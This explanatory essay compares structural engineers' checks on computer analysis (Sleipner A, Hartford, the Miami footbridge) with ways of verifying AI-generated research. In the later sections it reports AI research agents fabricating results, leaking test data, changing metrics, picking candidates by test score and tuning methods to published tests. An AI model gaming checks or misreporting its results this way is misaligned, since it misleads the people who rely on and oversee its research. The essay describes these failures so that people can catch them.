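# What structural engineering's response to analysis failures implies for verifying AI-generated research

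## Computer analysis, its failures and AI-generated research

Structural engineers use computer programs to calculate whether a building, bridge or offshore platform will stand. The calculations are usually right, but in a few well-documented cases a structure failed after the analysis had indicated it was safe. Engineers responded to those failures by developing habits for checking computed results. People who read research now face a similar problem, because AI systems can run experiments, write proofs and draft whole papers faster than anyone can review them.

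### What a structural analysis does

A structural analysis calculates how loads travel through beams, columns and walls to the ground, what forces and stresses they produce, and how far each part moves. The loads include the structure's own weight (the dead load), the people and vehicles on it, snow, wind and, for a platform at sea, water pressure. Stress is force divided by the area that carries it. If a steel bar with a cross-section of 500 square millimetres carries 100,000 newtons, about the weight of ten tonnes, the stress in it is 200 newtons per square millimetre. Ordinary structural steel begins to stretch permanently at around 250, so the bar holds. Engineers often express this comparison as the ratio of demand (the force a part must carry) to capacity (the force it can carry). If the ratio is above 1, the part is too weak.

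In a simple structure, the engineer can find every force from the rule that forces must balance. Most real structures have more unknown forces than that rule can settle. For a beam on three supports, for example, the total load alone does not determine how much of it the middle support carries. The engineer needs further equations, which require that the parts still fit together after they bend. Silman (2018), in *Structural Design and Thinking in Approximations*, recalled that early in his career anyone could write such equations, but solving them for more than four or five unknowns "loomed as a lifetime chore". His generation used approximate methods and a slide rule. A slide rule does not show where the decimal point goes, so they estimated the answer before they calculated it.

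Finite element analysis removed that limit. It divides the structure into many small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. For a small enough piece there is a simple rule that connects the forces on it with the movement of its corners. The program combines all these rules into one system of equations,

K u = f

where f lists the loads at the nodes, u lists the unknown movements of the nodes, and K is a large table of stiffnesses. It solves for u and then derives the stress in every piece from the movements. The answer is an approximation. It depends on the size and shape of the pieces and on what the engineer assumed about supports and connections.

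The gain from computer analysis was large. When Silman's firm repaired Fallingwater in 2002, it adjusted a three-dimensional computer model of Frank Lloyd Wright's house over a waterfall until the calculated sag of every cantilever matched the sag that had developed over sixty years. The engineers used the model to design the repair only after it matched. Silman thinks approximate methods could not have given such a precise answer.

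With computer analysis, engineers gave up the ability to follow each step. The designers of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, divided its concrete base into 23,000 elements, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). Models of such platforms have had as many as 1.5 million unknown movements (*Design analysis and code checking of a large reinforced concrete structure*). *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the Sleipner software checked several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of load, or roughly a million comparisons. The designers trusted the result enough to specify outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500. The software also selected the critical locations for the engineers to check by hand, so they never checked any that it had missed.

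Automation makes this worse in another way. Gardner points out in *Automation of the design process* that programs now pass data directly to one another, so an early error carries forward and becomes harder to spot. The engineering firm Arup warns in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* that designers can skip the simple early models and go straight to detailed ones that are "sometimes almost impossible to understand or check".

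### Three failures and the argument over blame

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut, a steel frame of about 91 by 110 metres, collapsed under snow on 18 January 1978. Some 5,000 basketball spectators had gone home hours earlier, and nobody died. In *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, Martin and Delatte (2001) present the collapse as a case of overconfidence in a computer model, which the engineers defended even after the frame had sagged twice as far as predicted.

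Sleipner A's concrete base sank in a fjord near Stavanger during a submersion test on 23 August 1991. Collins and colleagues put the total cost at about $700 million. The sinking has become the standard example of a wrong number in a very thorough analysis. At the walls that failed, the computed shear (the force that pushes one part of a wall past the next) was 53% of the correct value.

On 15 March 2018, a 174-foot span of an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a Miami road, killing six people and injuring ten. The NTSB's accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), reports that the designers had a model showing about twice the force they designed for and did not use it.

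Accounts differ on how much of this to blame on computers. The forensic engineer Sean Brady attributes the Hartford collapse to over-reliance on software, whose assumptions did not fit the real roof. He is more puzzled that the designers never went back to their results when the roof did not behave as expected. He thinks this was because they had persuaded the city to buy the program with the promise of saving half a million dollars, so doubting its output would have meant doubting the purchase. Gardner goes further, arguing that most computer-related errors come from correctly computing an unsuitable model and that every error ultimately leads back to people.

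That last claim is hard to deny as a statement about responsibility, but it is not very useful, since people write the software too. Sometimes the tool itself is wrong. CROSS (2026), a scheme through which engineers report safety concerns, published a case in which an analysis program's database held false data for a steel section. An engineer who used that section could have done everything else properly and still got a wrong answer.

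The causes of the three failures are also less clear-cut than short accounts suggest. At Sleipner, the owner's investigators found that correct forces alone would not have produced a sound design, because the joint needed a separate analysis that nobody had done. Collins and colleagues add that the design rules of the time greatly overestimated the wall's strength. At Hartford, one firm of investigators blamed bars that buckled sideways, another blamed bars that twisted, and a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a bad weld at the scoreboard. In Florida, the NTSB could not determine why the designers did not use their better figures.

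Gardner's narrower point about models does hold up, since none of these accounts traces a collapse to a computer's arithmetic error. Running the same calculation again would have returned the same answer in all three cases, so a useful check had to bring in something from outside the calculation.

### The four habits

Engineers rely on four such checks. A hand check is a short calculation, made without the original software, that estimates or bounds the result. Collins and colleagues hold that simple calculations can supply most of the important figures for even the most complex structure, and that engineers should always make them. An independent check is a second derivation by people or systems that do not share the first one's model, assumptions or tools. Hartford's licensing department had skipped the outside review it usually required for a project of that size, and Martin and Delatte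 report that investigators thought a second opinion would probably have found the faults. In a load test, engineers apply a known load to the finished structure and measure how it responds. Finally, engineers watch for physical warnings such as cracks, sagging and parts that no longer fit.

All four are older than the failures. When Silman's firm took its first design program to New York's Department of Buildings in 1970, officials asked for matching hand calculations. The failures changed the emphasis. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) called for more basic mechanics in teaching and closer links between preliminary design and the large computer model. Engineering New Zealand's *Are you too reliant on computer modelling* calls for a simplified hand check of every computer output. In May 2026, Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers published *Calculation models*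 (Lockhart, 2026), a guide that puts hand, finite element and automated calculations under one set of rules. The Institution's accompanying form, *Calculation model design and check certificate*, distinguishes several levels of checking, from a review of the process to spot checks on critical parts to a check of every element.

Practice lags behind the guidance. IStructE's *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a concrete slab in a house that cracked because it had less than half the reinforcement it needed. The software had treated the masonry walls above as stiff beams. Nobody had done a basic hand calculation, and the model had not been looked at independently.

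### What counts as AI-generated research

AI-generated research is research in which an AI system did most of the work, such as the experiments, the proof or the paper. For example, an AI agent, a system that uses its own tools to carry out long tasks in many steps, might choose a hypothesis, test it and write up the results. A scientist who asks a chatbot to tidy her English is still doing her own research.

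Most examples of AI-generated research come from machine learning. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, describes a system named FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Another system, The AI Scientist, wrote papers for about $15 each, less than most experts would charge for an hour of reading. In mathematics, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, written by an unreleased model. In alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, a typical case would be an agent that invents a method for detecting deception in other models, tries it on a few models trained to deceive, and reports how often it works.

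Kong and colleagues find that AI systems can produce plausible research faster than they can show it to be correct. Generated code may run but implement a different algorithm from the one the paper describes, and fluent text can hide unsupported claims. Stronger systems have since replaced many of those studied, so the error rates may well be out of date, but a reader still needs to know which kinds of error to look for.

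Kong and colleagues report that language models sometimes fabricate results, so a paper can contain a number that no experiment produced. This kind of failure has no counterpart at Hartford or Sleipner, because a structural program given a wrong model still returns the solution of that model.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification shows that a person or machine carried out a calculation or proof correctly. Validation shows that the thing calculated or proved is what one needed to know. (In "verifying research", the word has its looser sense of finding out whether a claim is true.) Guidance from the Institution of Engineers in Scotland lists validating the model and verifying the results as separate activities. It also separates the solution, which is the computer's raw output, from the accepted output, which someone has assessed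 and approved. *Essential Knowledge Text No.14 Principles for computer analysis of structures* (MacLeod and Weir, 2016) emphasises validation, which means making sure that the model validly represents the real structure.

Hartford shows the difference in numbers. The design called for a brace every 15 feet along the top bars at the edges of the roof. In the roof as built, Martin and Delatte report, those bars had a brace only every 30 feet. A slender bar under compression buckles at a load of

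P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and L is the free length between braces. Doubling L divides P by four. A calculation for 15-foot bars could pass every verification, correct to the last decimal, and still be about a roof that nobody had built.

Suppose, as an example from research, that an AI agent tests 20 variants of a method and reports that the best one raises accuracy from 73% to 77% on 500 test questions. To verify the claim, a reader would rerun the code, check that it does what the paper describes, and confirm that the number of correct answers rose from 365 to 385. Even if all of that holds, the 77% does not settle whether the method will help on new questions, which is presumably what the reader wants to know. Because the agent picked the highest-scoring of 20 variants, part of the gain may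 be luck with these particular questions. The questions may also test the wrong skill. Both are problems of validation, and rerunning the code would not expose them.

### Which remedies might carry over

An engineer with software output and a reader with an AI-written paper both have a result that they did not derive and cannot retrace. The engineer has four remedies, each with a plausible equivalent in research. The reader can estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce, have someone else obtain the result by a different method, try the paper's method on new data, or investigate a detail that does not fit. These checks may work less well for papers than for bridges, for two main reasons.

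The Sleipner wall failed under about 65 metres of water, regardless of what the analysis had predicted, but a false paper can stay in the literature for years with no visible sign of error. This is a serious objection to borrowing load tests and attention to warnings from structural engineering, because both depend on a physical object that responds. It is a weaker objection to borrowing hand checks and independent models, which engineers use before there is any structure to observe. The objection also matters more in some fields than in others. A claim about test accuracy can soon be checked on new questions, while there may be nothing to check a claim about how future AI systems will behave against.

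The other doubt is that engineers work to codified loads, while research has no general code that fixes how many reruns, which data or how determined a critic a result must survive. According to the NTSB, the American bridge specifications required the Florida designers to multiply the dead load by 1.25 and the weight of pedestrians by 1.75. A span that weighs 400 tonnes and may carry 100 tonnes of people must therefore be designed to hold 400 × 1.25 + 100 × 1.75 = 675 tonnes, and anyone who checks the design starts from the same figure. The code did not prevent the collapse, since the designers also applied the 1.25 where the extra weight made the joint look stronger than it was. But the investigators could check the calculation against a written rule and identify the factor that was wrong.

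## Stating what a result must withstand

An engineer checking a bridge design starts with a list of the loads it must carry. A reader checking an AI-generated paper first has to write a similar list of what its result must withstand, because otherwise it is unclear what passing a check would prove. Structural codes show what a useful list contains.

### What a structural code prescribes

A code names the ways a structure can fail, which engineers call limit states. Collapse is a limit state, and so is a floor that vibrates too much for the people on it. The code's writers decide how unlikely each one must be. They express that decision as loads and factors, so designers never have to calculate a probability. In the United States the loads come from ASCE 7, a standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers. According to ASCE, it covers dead and live loads, soil, flood, tsunami, snow, rain,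 ice, earthquake, wind and fire.

The worst loads rarely arrive together, so the code combines them at reduced values. One combination in the current edition, which the International Code Council's *Demystifying Loads for Building Officials* (2024) uses as an example, is

1.2D + 1.6L + 0.3S

where D is the dead load, L the live load (people, furniture and anything else that comes and goes) and S the snow load. Another combination, 1.2D + 1.0S + L, takes the snow at its full value. Suppose a column carries 100 tonnes of dead load, 50 of live load and 60 of snow. The first formula gives 120 + 80 + 18 = 218 tonnes and the second gives 120 + 60 + 50 = 230, so the column has to hold 230. The designer also multiplies the column's calculated strength by a factor below 1, because that strength is uncertain too.

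Where weight helps, as when it holds a tower down against the wind, the designer may count only 0.9 of it. Bruce Ellingwood and three colleagues illustrated the danger of counting too much in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a 1980 report for the National Bureau of Standards. In their example, a tower's weight compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, and the wind pulls on it with 500. The net tension is 100, half of the 200 that the material can take. If the wind's pull increases by 20%, to 600, the net tension doubles and uses up the whole strength. The report mentions the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England as a failure of this kind. The Florida designers made a similar error when their calculations increased a weight that strengthened their joint.

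### The reliability index

Behind the factors is a measure of how far the strength of a part lies above the load on it, given how much both vary. Engineers call it the reliability index:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter. Take a beam with a mean strength of 160 and a standard deviation of 16, under a load with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 12. The index is

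(160 − 100) / √(16² + 12²) = 60 / 20 = 3.0

If strength and load are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of about 0.14%, or once in 740 cases. If the standard deviation of the load doubles to 24, the index falls to about 2.1 and the failure probability rises fourteenfold to about 1.9%, even though the average strength is still 60% higher than the average load.

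*Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard's target for ordinary buildings as a reliability index of 3.0, which corresponds to about 3 failures per 100,000 buildings a year. Over 50 years, the period Ellingwood's group used, that is about 0.15%, close to the 0.1% above.

The target came from existing design rules rather than a theory of how safe a building ought to be. Until the 1960s, code writers set margins by judgment. They might, for example, keep the stress below 60% of the level at which steel yields. Ellingwood recalls in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* that no one knew what risk of failure this left. His group calculated the index for many kinds of beams, columns and walls that met the existing rules. The typical value was 3.0 for dead load with people or snow, 2.5 with wind and 1.75 with earthquakes. The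 group then chose factors that would reproduce those levels. It kept the low earthquake figure and suggested that the profession debate it.

Failures also shaped the codes. Ellingwood lists the Hartford collapse and the 1971 San Fernando earthquake among the events whose investigation exposed gaps in them. The numbers in a code therefore reflect experience with structures that fell as well as the many more that stood.

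Ellingwood's group called the failure probability corresponding to an index of 3.0 "notional" where the true distributions are unknown, and used it only to compare designs. *Target Reliability*, a chapter of a model code by JCSS, an international committee on structural safety, sets targets that exclude failures caused by human error or ignorance. It assumes that supervision of design and construction will prevent gross errors. Hartford, Sleipner and the Florida bridge all involved such errors, so the index could not have shown how likely any of them was to fail. European codes address human error separately, by requiring that it not cause damage out of proportion to the original mistake, according to the European Commission's research centre, the JRC.

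### The demands on the example claim

To show that the method will help on new questions, the example claim of a rise from 73% to 77% has to withstand at least six things:

- Chance variation. The gain consists of 20 more correct answers, and another 500 questions of the same kind would have produced a different number.
- Selection of the best variant. The luck that comes from picking the best of 20 can be large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of questions. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than on fresh questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. An error at the upper end of that second range would wipe out a 4-point gain.
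- Leakage of test data into training. If the agent's training data contained 20 test questions that the old method got wrong, memorising them would be enough to produce the whole gain.
- A weak baseline. The 73% may belong to a method that nobody had tried to improve. When Hu and Tang's models started from a one-sentence instruction for sorting questions by type, 75 to 100% of their first rewrites were improvements. After the first round, across all tasks, only 4 to 39% were.
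- A changed metric. The agent may have begun by counting exact answers and ended by counting answers that another model judged close enough. Twenty generous marks would do.
- A new dataset. Hu and Tang found that selecting on more questions led to larger real gains on the question-sorting task but not on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

These problems occur in practice. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo and colleagues found leaked data and misused metrics in AI research systems. They also found that version 2 of The AI Scientist selected the candidate with the best test performance in 82% of 200 trials, compared with 31.5% in the control set.

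The severity of each demand should depend on how the result will be used. Building codes set higher loads for a hospital than for a barn, and JCSS's target failure rates range from about 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in a million, depending on the consequences of failure and the cost of preventing it. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes something similar for research by AI agents: automated checks for routine results, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and a full review when the stakes are high. Under such a scheme, a company would need to test the agent's method on the new dataset before relying on it for medical advice, but not before trying it on the company's own questions.

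### Acceptance criteria fixed in advance

A list of demands is of little use if the tester can decide afterwards what counts as meeting them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. It used 2,430 specifications, which differed in the model, the prompt, the questions, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Some specifications showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse, so a researcher who reported only one could have claimed any of these results.

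Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. In the proposed template, researchers state the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, which is some evidence that preregistration prevents selective reporting, although people who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

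Hu and Tang preregistered their own comparison of acceptance rules and found that neither of two more cautious rules beat simply keeping whatever scored better. Some of their other hypotheses held only in part or not at all. If they had been free to choose the analysis afterwards, they could probably have told a better story.

Before seeing any new result, the reader might write down this test for the example claim. Someone other than the agent will run the chosen variant once on 2,000 fresh questions, alongside a baseline given as much tuning, and count only exact answers. The claim passes if the variant beats the baseline by at least 2 percentage points.

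The number of questions matters here. Hu and Tang give the variance of a measured gain on fresh questions as

(q − Δ²) / n

where q is the share of questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong, Δ is the true gain and n is the number of questions. If q is 20%, which is an assumption, 2,000 questions give a standard deviation of about 1 point. A method with no real advantage would then pass about 2% of the time, and a method with a true gain of 4 points would fail about 2% of the time. In engineering terms, both have an index of 2 against the wrong verdict. With only 64 fresh questions, Hu and Tang's estimates were free of bias on average, but a single one was typically off by about 6 points. That would make the test useless for a gain of 4.

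Such criteria do part of what a building code does, by giving every checker the same requirement and preventing the agent, or an enthusiastic reader, from changing it once the result is in. This criterion covers chance, selection, the baseline and the metric, as well as leakage if the questions are too new to be in the training data. It covers the new dataset only if some of the questions come from a different source. It cannot show that 2 points is the right threshold, because that depends on what a gain is worth to the reader.

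### Whether a list can work without a code behind it

Research has no official code, which remains an objection to such criteria. The reader above chose 2 points and 2,000 questions, but the agent's developer might choose half a point and 200 questions. For some claims, experts may not agree on any criterion. Even where they agree, they can't base their numbers on a record like the one Ellingwood's group had.

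Psychology has something close to such a record. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which researchers repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did. Statistical significance was in effect the field's acceptance criterion, and many results that met it did not hold up. Calibrating criteria for AI-generated research in the same way would require following a large number of accepted claims and counting how many held up.

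One reply is that official codes have been wrong too. Under the Norwegian code's shear rules, the Sleipner wall should have held until the water was 120 metres deep, almost twice the depth at which it failed. Until its 2022 edition, ASCE 7 gave Baltimore a ground snow load of 25 pounds per square foot, multiplied by a factor of 1.6, for a design load of 40. The new design load is 60. Maguire and colleagues explain that the old factor came from an average over eight places and was too low for cities where snow is usually light but occasionally very heavy. European codes do not produce uniform safety either. A JRC study of different countries' rules found reliability indices from 2.9 to 6.8 for individual structural members. This reply seems right, but a written requirement can be useful even when it is wrong, because people can find the mistake in it, as they did with Baltimore's snow load.

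The reply does not answer a second objection, which is that an AI system can optimise against a published list. Human designers also trim their structures to what the code allows, as Sleipner's did with their 490-millimetre walls, but the snow or water that later loads the structure does not depend on the design or the code. A research claim may never face any test other than the published one. If an agent has tuned its method to that test, a good score is weak evidence of anything else.

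This can happen without intent to cheat. Hu and Tang's models kept the changes that scored better on the same 16 questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, their scores on those questions had risen about 14 points more than their accuracy on new ones.

The best protection is to publish the kinds of demand and keep the particular questions secret. The agent's developer may know that the method will be tested on 2,000 new questions, compared with an equally tuned baseline and scored by its number of exact answers, as long as nobody shows the agent the questions. This takes more work than a building code does, because even good questions must be replaced once an agent has been able to learn from them. By contrast, Maguire and colleagues could correct the snow map with 40 more years of measurements because the snow had not adapted to the old one.

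## Checking a result with a rough hand calculation

Once a reader has written down what a result must withstand, the easiest check is a rough hand calculation. Engineers who argue for such checks often cite Sleipner A, where a two-line calculation for the wall that broke gives almost twice the force that the computer analysis gave.

### How Sleipner A sank

Norwegian Contractors had already built eleven concrete bases of Sleipner's type, some of them far larger. Such a base is a cluster of hollow cells that floats. To fit the steel deck, the builders let water into the cells until the base is almost submerged, float the deck over it and pump the water out. When almost submerged, the base sits about 20 metres deeper than it ever will in service, so this is when the water presses hardest on its walls. Collins and colleagues note that designers cannot simply thicken the walls, because a base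 that is too heavy will not float. They therefore work with rather low safety factors.

Sleipner's base had 24 cells. Where the inner walls met, they enclosed 32 small triangular shafts called tricells. The tricells had openings at the top, so seawater filled them as the base went down and pushed on their walls from inside. On the earlier Gullfaks platforms, the company had closed the tricells and controlled the pressure with pipes. Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, which draws on internal reports and interviews with the engineers, found that the planners had judged the pipes unnecessary for Sleipner.

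At 05.49 on 23 August 1991, the 22 people on board the base heard a loud bang and then two smaller ones. The base was about 5 metres short of the depth needed to fit the deck. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into one of the shafts, and the pumps could not keep up. Everyone escaped. The base sank about 18 minutes after the first bang, imploded on the way down and hit the bottom hard enough to register at seismological stations.

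That left the investigators with rubble. Oil & Gas Journal reported that the owner, Statoil, looked at 24 other possible causes before it settled on a tricell wall. Two mistakes had combined there. First, the analysis of the whole structure underestimated the shear at the ends of the wall, by 47% (SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute), about 45% (the engineering simulation association NAFEMS) or 43% (Wackers). If the shortfall was 47%, the true shear was 1.9 times the computed one. Second, the rules for the wall's strength overstated how much the compression along its length strengthened it.

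| Depth of water at the wall | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 62 m | failure according to a nonlinear computer analysis made after the sinking |
| about 65 m | actual failure |
| 70 m | depth the wall should have resisted safely |
| 105 m | minimum failure depth for a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | failure according to the design rules |

Because of the two mistakes, the designers left out stirrups where the wall later failed. Stirrups are steel bars that run through the thickness of a wall and hold it together against shear. The ones lower down stopped just below the failure.

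The 62-metre figure comes from Collins and Vecchio, whom the design firm hired after the sinking. They used a finite element program that models how reinforced concrete actually behaves under load, and their first run came within 3 metres of the actual failure. They also tested changes to the design, running 14 analyses in all. Either placing stirrups further up the wall or making the steel bars across the corner half a metre longer would have let the wall resist about 20 metres more water. Either change would probably have let the platform survive the fitting of the deck, but with a safety factor well below 1.5.

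This was an impressive prediction, but not a rough check. It relied on special test facilities and about 25 years of work on the software, and the analysts already knew which wall had failed.

### The wall as a beam

A much simpler calculation deals with the shear alone. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) treats the wall as a beam. Imagine a horizontal strip of the wall, one metre high, that spans 5 metres between two corners. Water presses on it evenly with a pressure w. The total force on the strip is w times its length L, and since both ends are alike, each must carry half:

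V = wL / 2

V is the shear at the end of the wall. If the corners were completely rigid, the bending moment there (the turning effect that tries to snap the wall off at the corner) would be

M = wL² / 12

For a pressure of 1 newton per square metre, V is 2.5 newtons and M is 2.083 newton-metres. At a depth of 65 metres, the pressure of seawater is its density times gravity times depth, or 1,025 × 9.81 × 65, which is about 654,000 newtons per square metre. So

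V = 654,000 × 5 / 2 ≈ 1.6 million newtons

for every metre of the wall's height, roughly the weight of 165 tonnes. An analysis that came out 47% too low would have reported about 0.87 million.

The hand calculation simplifies the geometry. The designers of the real tricells filled the sharp corners with concrete, which shortened the span. But the span would have to be about 2.65 metres instead of 5 to bring the shear down to 0.87 million newtons, and that difference would be obvious on a drawing. When NAFEMS compared its hand figures with a refined computer model of the same simplified shape, the shear agreed exactly. The moment in the computer model was about 12% lower, because the corners flex slightly, and the force along the wall was 10% higher. Errors of that size matter little when the aim is to catch a figure that is wrong by a factor of nearly two.

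NAFEMS also shows how a computer analysis can get something this simple wrong. The shear in the wall is zero at mid-span and increases linearly towards the ends. The elements NAFEMS used give the stress at their centres. In the simplest mesh, an element's centre is halfway between mid-span and the end, where the shear is half its maximum. An engineer who took this value as the maximum would underestimate it by 50%. With distorted elements like those in the Sleipner model, the result was 62% too low.

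Adding up the forces at the model's nodes also gives the correct shear, even with the coarsest mesh, because those forces have to balance the load.

NAFEMS concludes that a hand calculation would have been enough to design the tricell, and that the Sleipner engineers apparently did not make one. The first conclusion may be too strong, because the Norwegian shear rules followed American ones that Selby, Vecchio and Collins (1997), in *The Failure of an Offshore Platform*, judged "very unconservative". If the 120 metres reflects the rules alone, an engineer who applied them to the correct shear might still have approved the wall, and the joint needed its own analysis in any case. But a hand check would have shown that the computed shear force was wrong by almost half at one of the most heavily loaded walls in the structure. It would then have been hard to trust any other shear force from the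 same mesh without finding the cause of the error.

### Choosing what to check

Sleipner's engineers checked by hand the places that the software had listed as critical. The software ranked places by comparing the force on each with its strength, so the shear error alone would make a wall that was about to break look only half loaded. The list therefore left out the ends of the tricell walls, and checking the listed places more carefully would not have helped.

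So the checker has to choose what to check without relying on the output. For a platform base, the checker might choose places where the water is deepest, where a wall is long for its thickness, or where an earlier structure had trouble. The last criterion would have led the checker to the tricells. Wackers reports that cracks formed in the tricell corners of the Statfjord A platform when Norwegian Contractors built it in the 1970s.

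The human reviewers also worked from material that others had selected. Statoil decided which documents the outside reviewer, Veritec, would see. The printed analysis report had graphs for some typical details and loads, but many of the other results went to the next firm as data files. Veritec raised concerns about long, narrow elements in the model. The design team reviewed the irregular elements and proposed corrections to some in the domes, but left those in the tricells unchanged. The angles of the tricell elements were off by 13 and 26 degrees, within the 45-degree limit in the team's handbook. The team had also cut the number of elements in each tricell wall from six to four after filling in the corners, and considered this harmless.

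Collins and colleagues note that the project's quality assurance was expensive and very formal but still missed the errors. Wackers gives a likely reason: the company had written its quality manual to fit national standards and Statoil's requirements, and the manual did not describe how its engineers had built eleven platforms. Such a procedure can confirm that someone reviewed the analysis, but it does not produce a second figure for the shear.

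Wackers concludes instead that there was no error. The team broke no rule, every reviewer approved the design, and the mistakes became visible only once investigators knew which wall had failed. He quotes a professor in Trondheim who said that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results could not be right. Wackers replies that this is easy to say once somebody has pointed to the place.

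This is a fair defence of the engineers but a less convincing objection to hand checks, because an engineer can check a wall without suspecting it. The 32 tricells repeated one basic shape, so a single beam calculation at the greatest depth, which takes a few minutes, would have covered the worst case for all of them. Norwegian Contractors was also building the Draugen platform for Shell at the time, and the Norwegian Petroleum Museum reports that its base had the same error. Shell stopped work on that base for about three months while it waited for independent analyses.

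Another possible remedy is for commercial programs to warn users automatically when there is a risk of error, as *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* recommends. Such warnings are useful, but the program used for Sleipner already rejected very irregular elements, and it still accepted the ones in the designers' model. An engineer who checks only what the program flags could miss an error as Sleipner's designers did.

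### The replacement

Statoil had contracts to deliver gas from October 1993, and Collins and colleagues estimated that the lost production was worth perhaps $1 million a day. Repairing the analysis software would have taken too long, so the engineers designed the new base by hand, with the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier. By the time they had new computer results, they had finished the design and built most of the structure.

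Wackers gives a slightly different account, in which the new base largely followed the old design, with thicker walls and better corners, and the engineers used manual calculations to check the computer analysis. Collins and Vecchio had worked for the design firm, so their account probably deserves more weight. In both accounts, the engineers relied on hand calculation when replacing a structure that had cost $180 million.

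The deck went on in late April 1993 and gas flowed that August, in time for the first deliveries. In *Sleipner A GBS*, Lindberg reports that the new base had larger safety margins and much more reinforcement. A designer who works from rough figures generally needs a safety margin larger than the possible error in those figures, and here the extra steel provided it.

### Other quick checks

Several other checks take only minutes. Jones suggests in *Error Checking and the Black Box* adding up the forces in all the columns under a floor and comparing the sum with the load on it. If a floor of 600 square metres carries 8 kilonewtons per square metre, the columns must carry 4,800 kilonewtons between them. If the forces add up to only 4,000, the model has lost a sixth of the load. The engineer has to leave out the code's load factors and reductions, which would distort the sum.

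Jones also looks at how the structure moves. A beam that runs over a middle support should curve smoothly across it, so a sharp kink there means a mistake in the model. In his experience, a faulty model usually has the wrong supports or connections. Simple scaling rules help too. Under the same load per metre, a simple beam of twice the length sags sixteen times as much, so an output that shows four times as much is wrong.

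He recommends working out a rough answer before running the program, so that the engineer can tell at once whether the output is plausible. An engineer who sees the output first can usually think of a reason why it might be right.

Thomas (2009), in *If You Want it Done Right, Do it Yourself*, warns that a program may skip a check because nobody requested it. The option to check a beam for twisting might be hidden in a sub-menu, and until someone finds it, the screen shows no failed parts. He believes a thorough hand check should have revealed the errors at Hartford, because it forces the engineer to consider the assumptions at each stage.

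Whether a rough hand calculation catches an error depends on where the engineer gets the numbers. Thomas reports that the Hartford designers assumed a dead load 20% too low. Adding up the column forces in their model would not have revealed this, because the total would have matched the load they had entered. To find the error, someone would have had to work out the weight of the roof again from the drawings. They would also have had to take the spacing of the braces from the drawings, though an engineer could easily have copied it from the model into a hand calculation.

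### The same checks for a paper

The research counterpart of adding up the column forces is recomputing the headline number from the raw data. For the example claim, this means counting the correct answers in the agent's own records. Sometimes an error is visible from the number alone. With 500 questions, each correct answer contributes 0.2 percentage points, so an accuracy of 77.3% is impossible. Language models sometimes make up results, so it is worth checking for impossible numbers like this.

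A limiting case is a case simple enough that the answer is known beforehand. If the reader switches off the new part of the method, accuracy should fall back to 73%. If the questions have four options and the reader shuffles the answer key, accuracy should drop to about 25%. A method that still scores 60% with a shuffled key must have improper access to the answers.

Bounds are often the quickest way to catch an impossible claim. Suppose the agent's method changes only how the model handles arithmetic, and only 50 of the 500 questions involve any. If the old method already got 30 of those right, the new one can gain at most 20, or 4 percentage points. The reported gain would require a perfect score on the arithmetic questions. Bounds also work for time. Twenty training runs of three hours each take 60 hours on one machine, so an agent with only that machine cannot have finished them in a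 day.

Comparing a score with a trivial baseline shows how good the score is. Suppose an agent reports a detector for deceptive answers that is right 91% of the time. If 90% of the test answers are honest, a detector that labels every answer "honest" is right 90% of the time without detecting any deception.

An agent that writes a paper also chooses which tables, comparisons and sample answers to include. A reader who checks those, or who asks the agent where its work is weakest, is letting the agent decide what gets checked. It is better to choose items to check from the raw records.

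A small sample can expose grading errors if the reader draws it from the answers that produced the gain. Suppose that, of the 500 questions, only the new method is marked right on 60 and only the old method on 40, which gives the net gain of 20. Suppose also that 20 of the 60 are wrong answers that a lenient grader accepted. A reader who checks ten of the new method's answers at random from all 500 has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one of these. A reader who takes the ten at random from the 60 has a 99% chance.

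### How much of the gain could be luck

The most useful hand calculation for the example claim estimates what chance alone would produce. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy and n the number of questions. With p at 75%, midway between the two reported scores, it is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.019

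or 1.9 percentage points. A method whose true accuracy is 75% will quite often score 73% or 77%.

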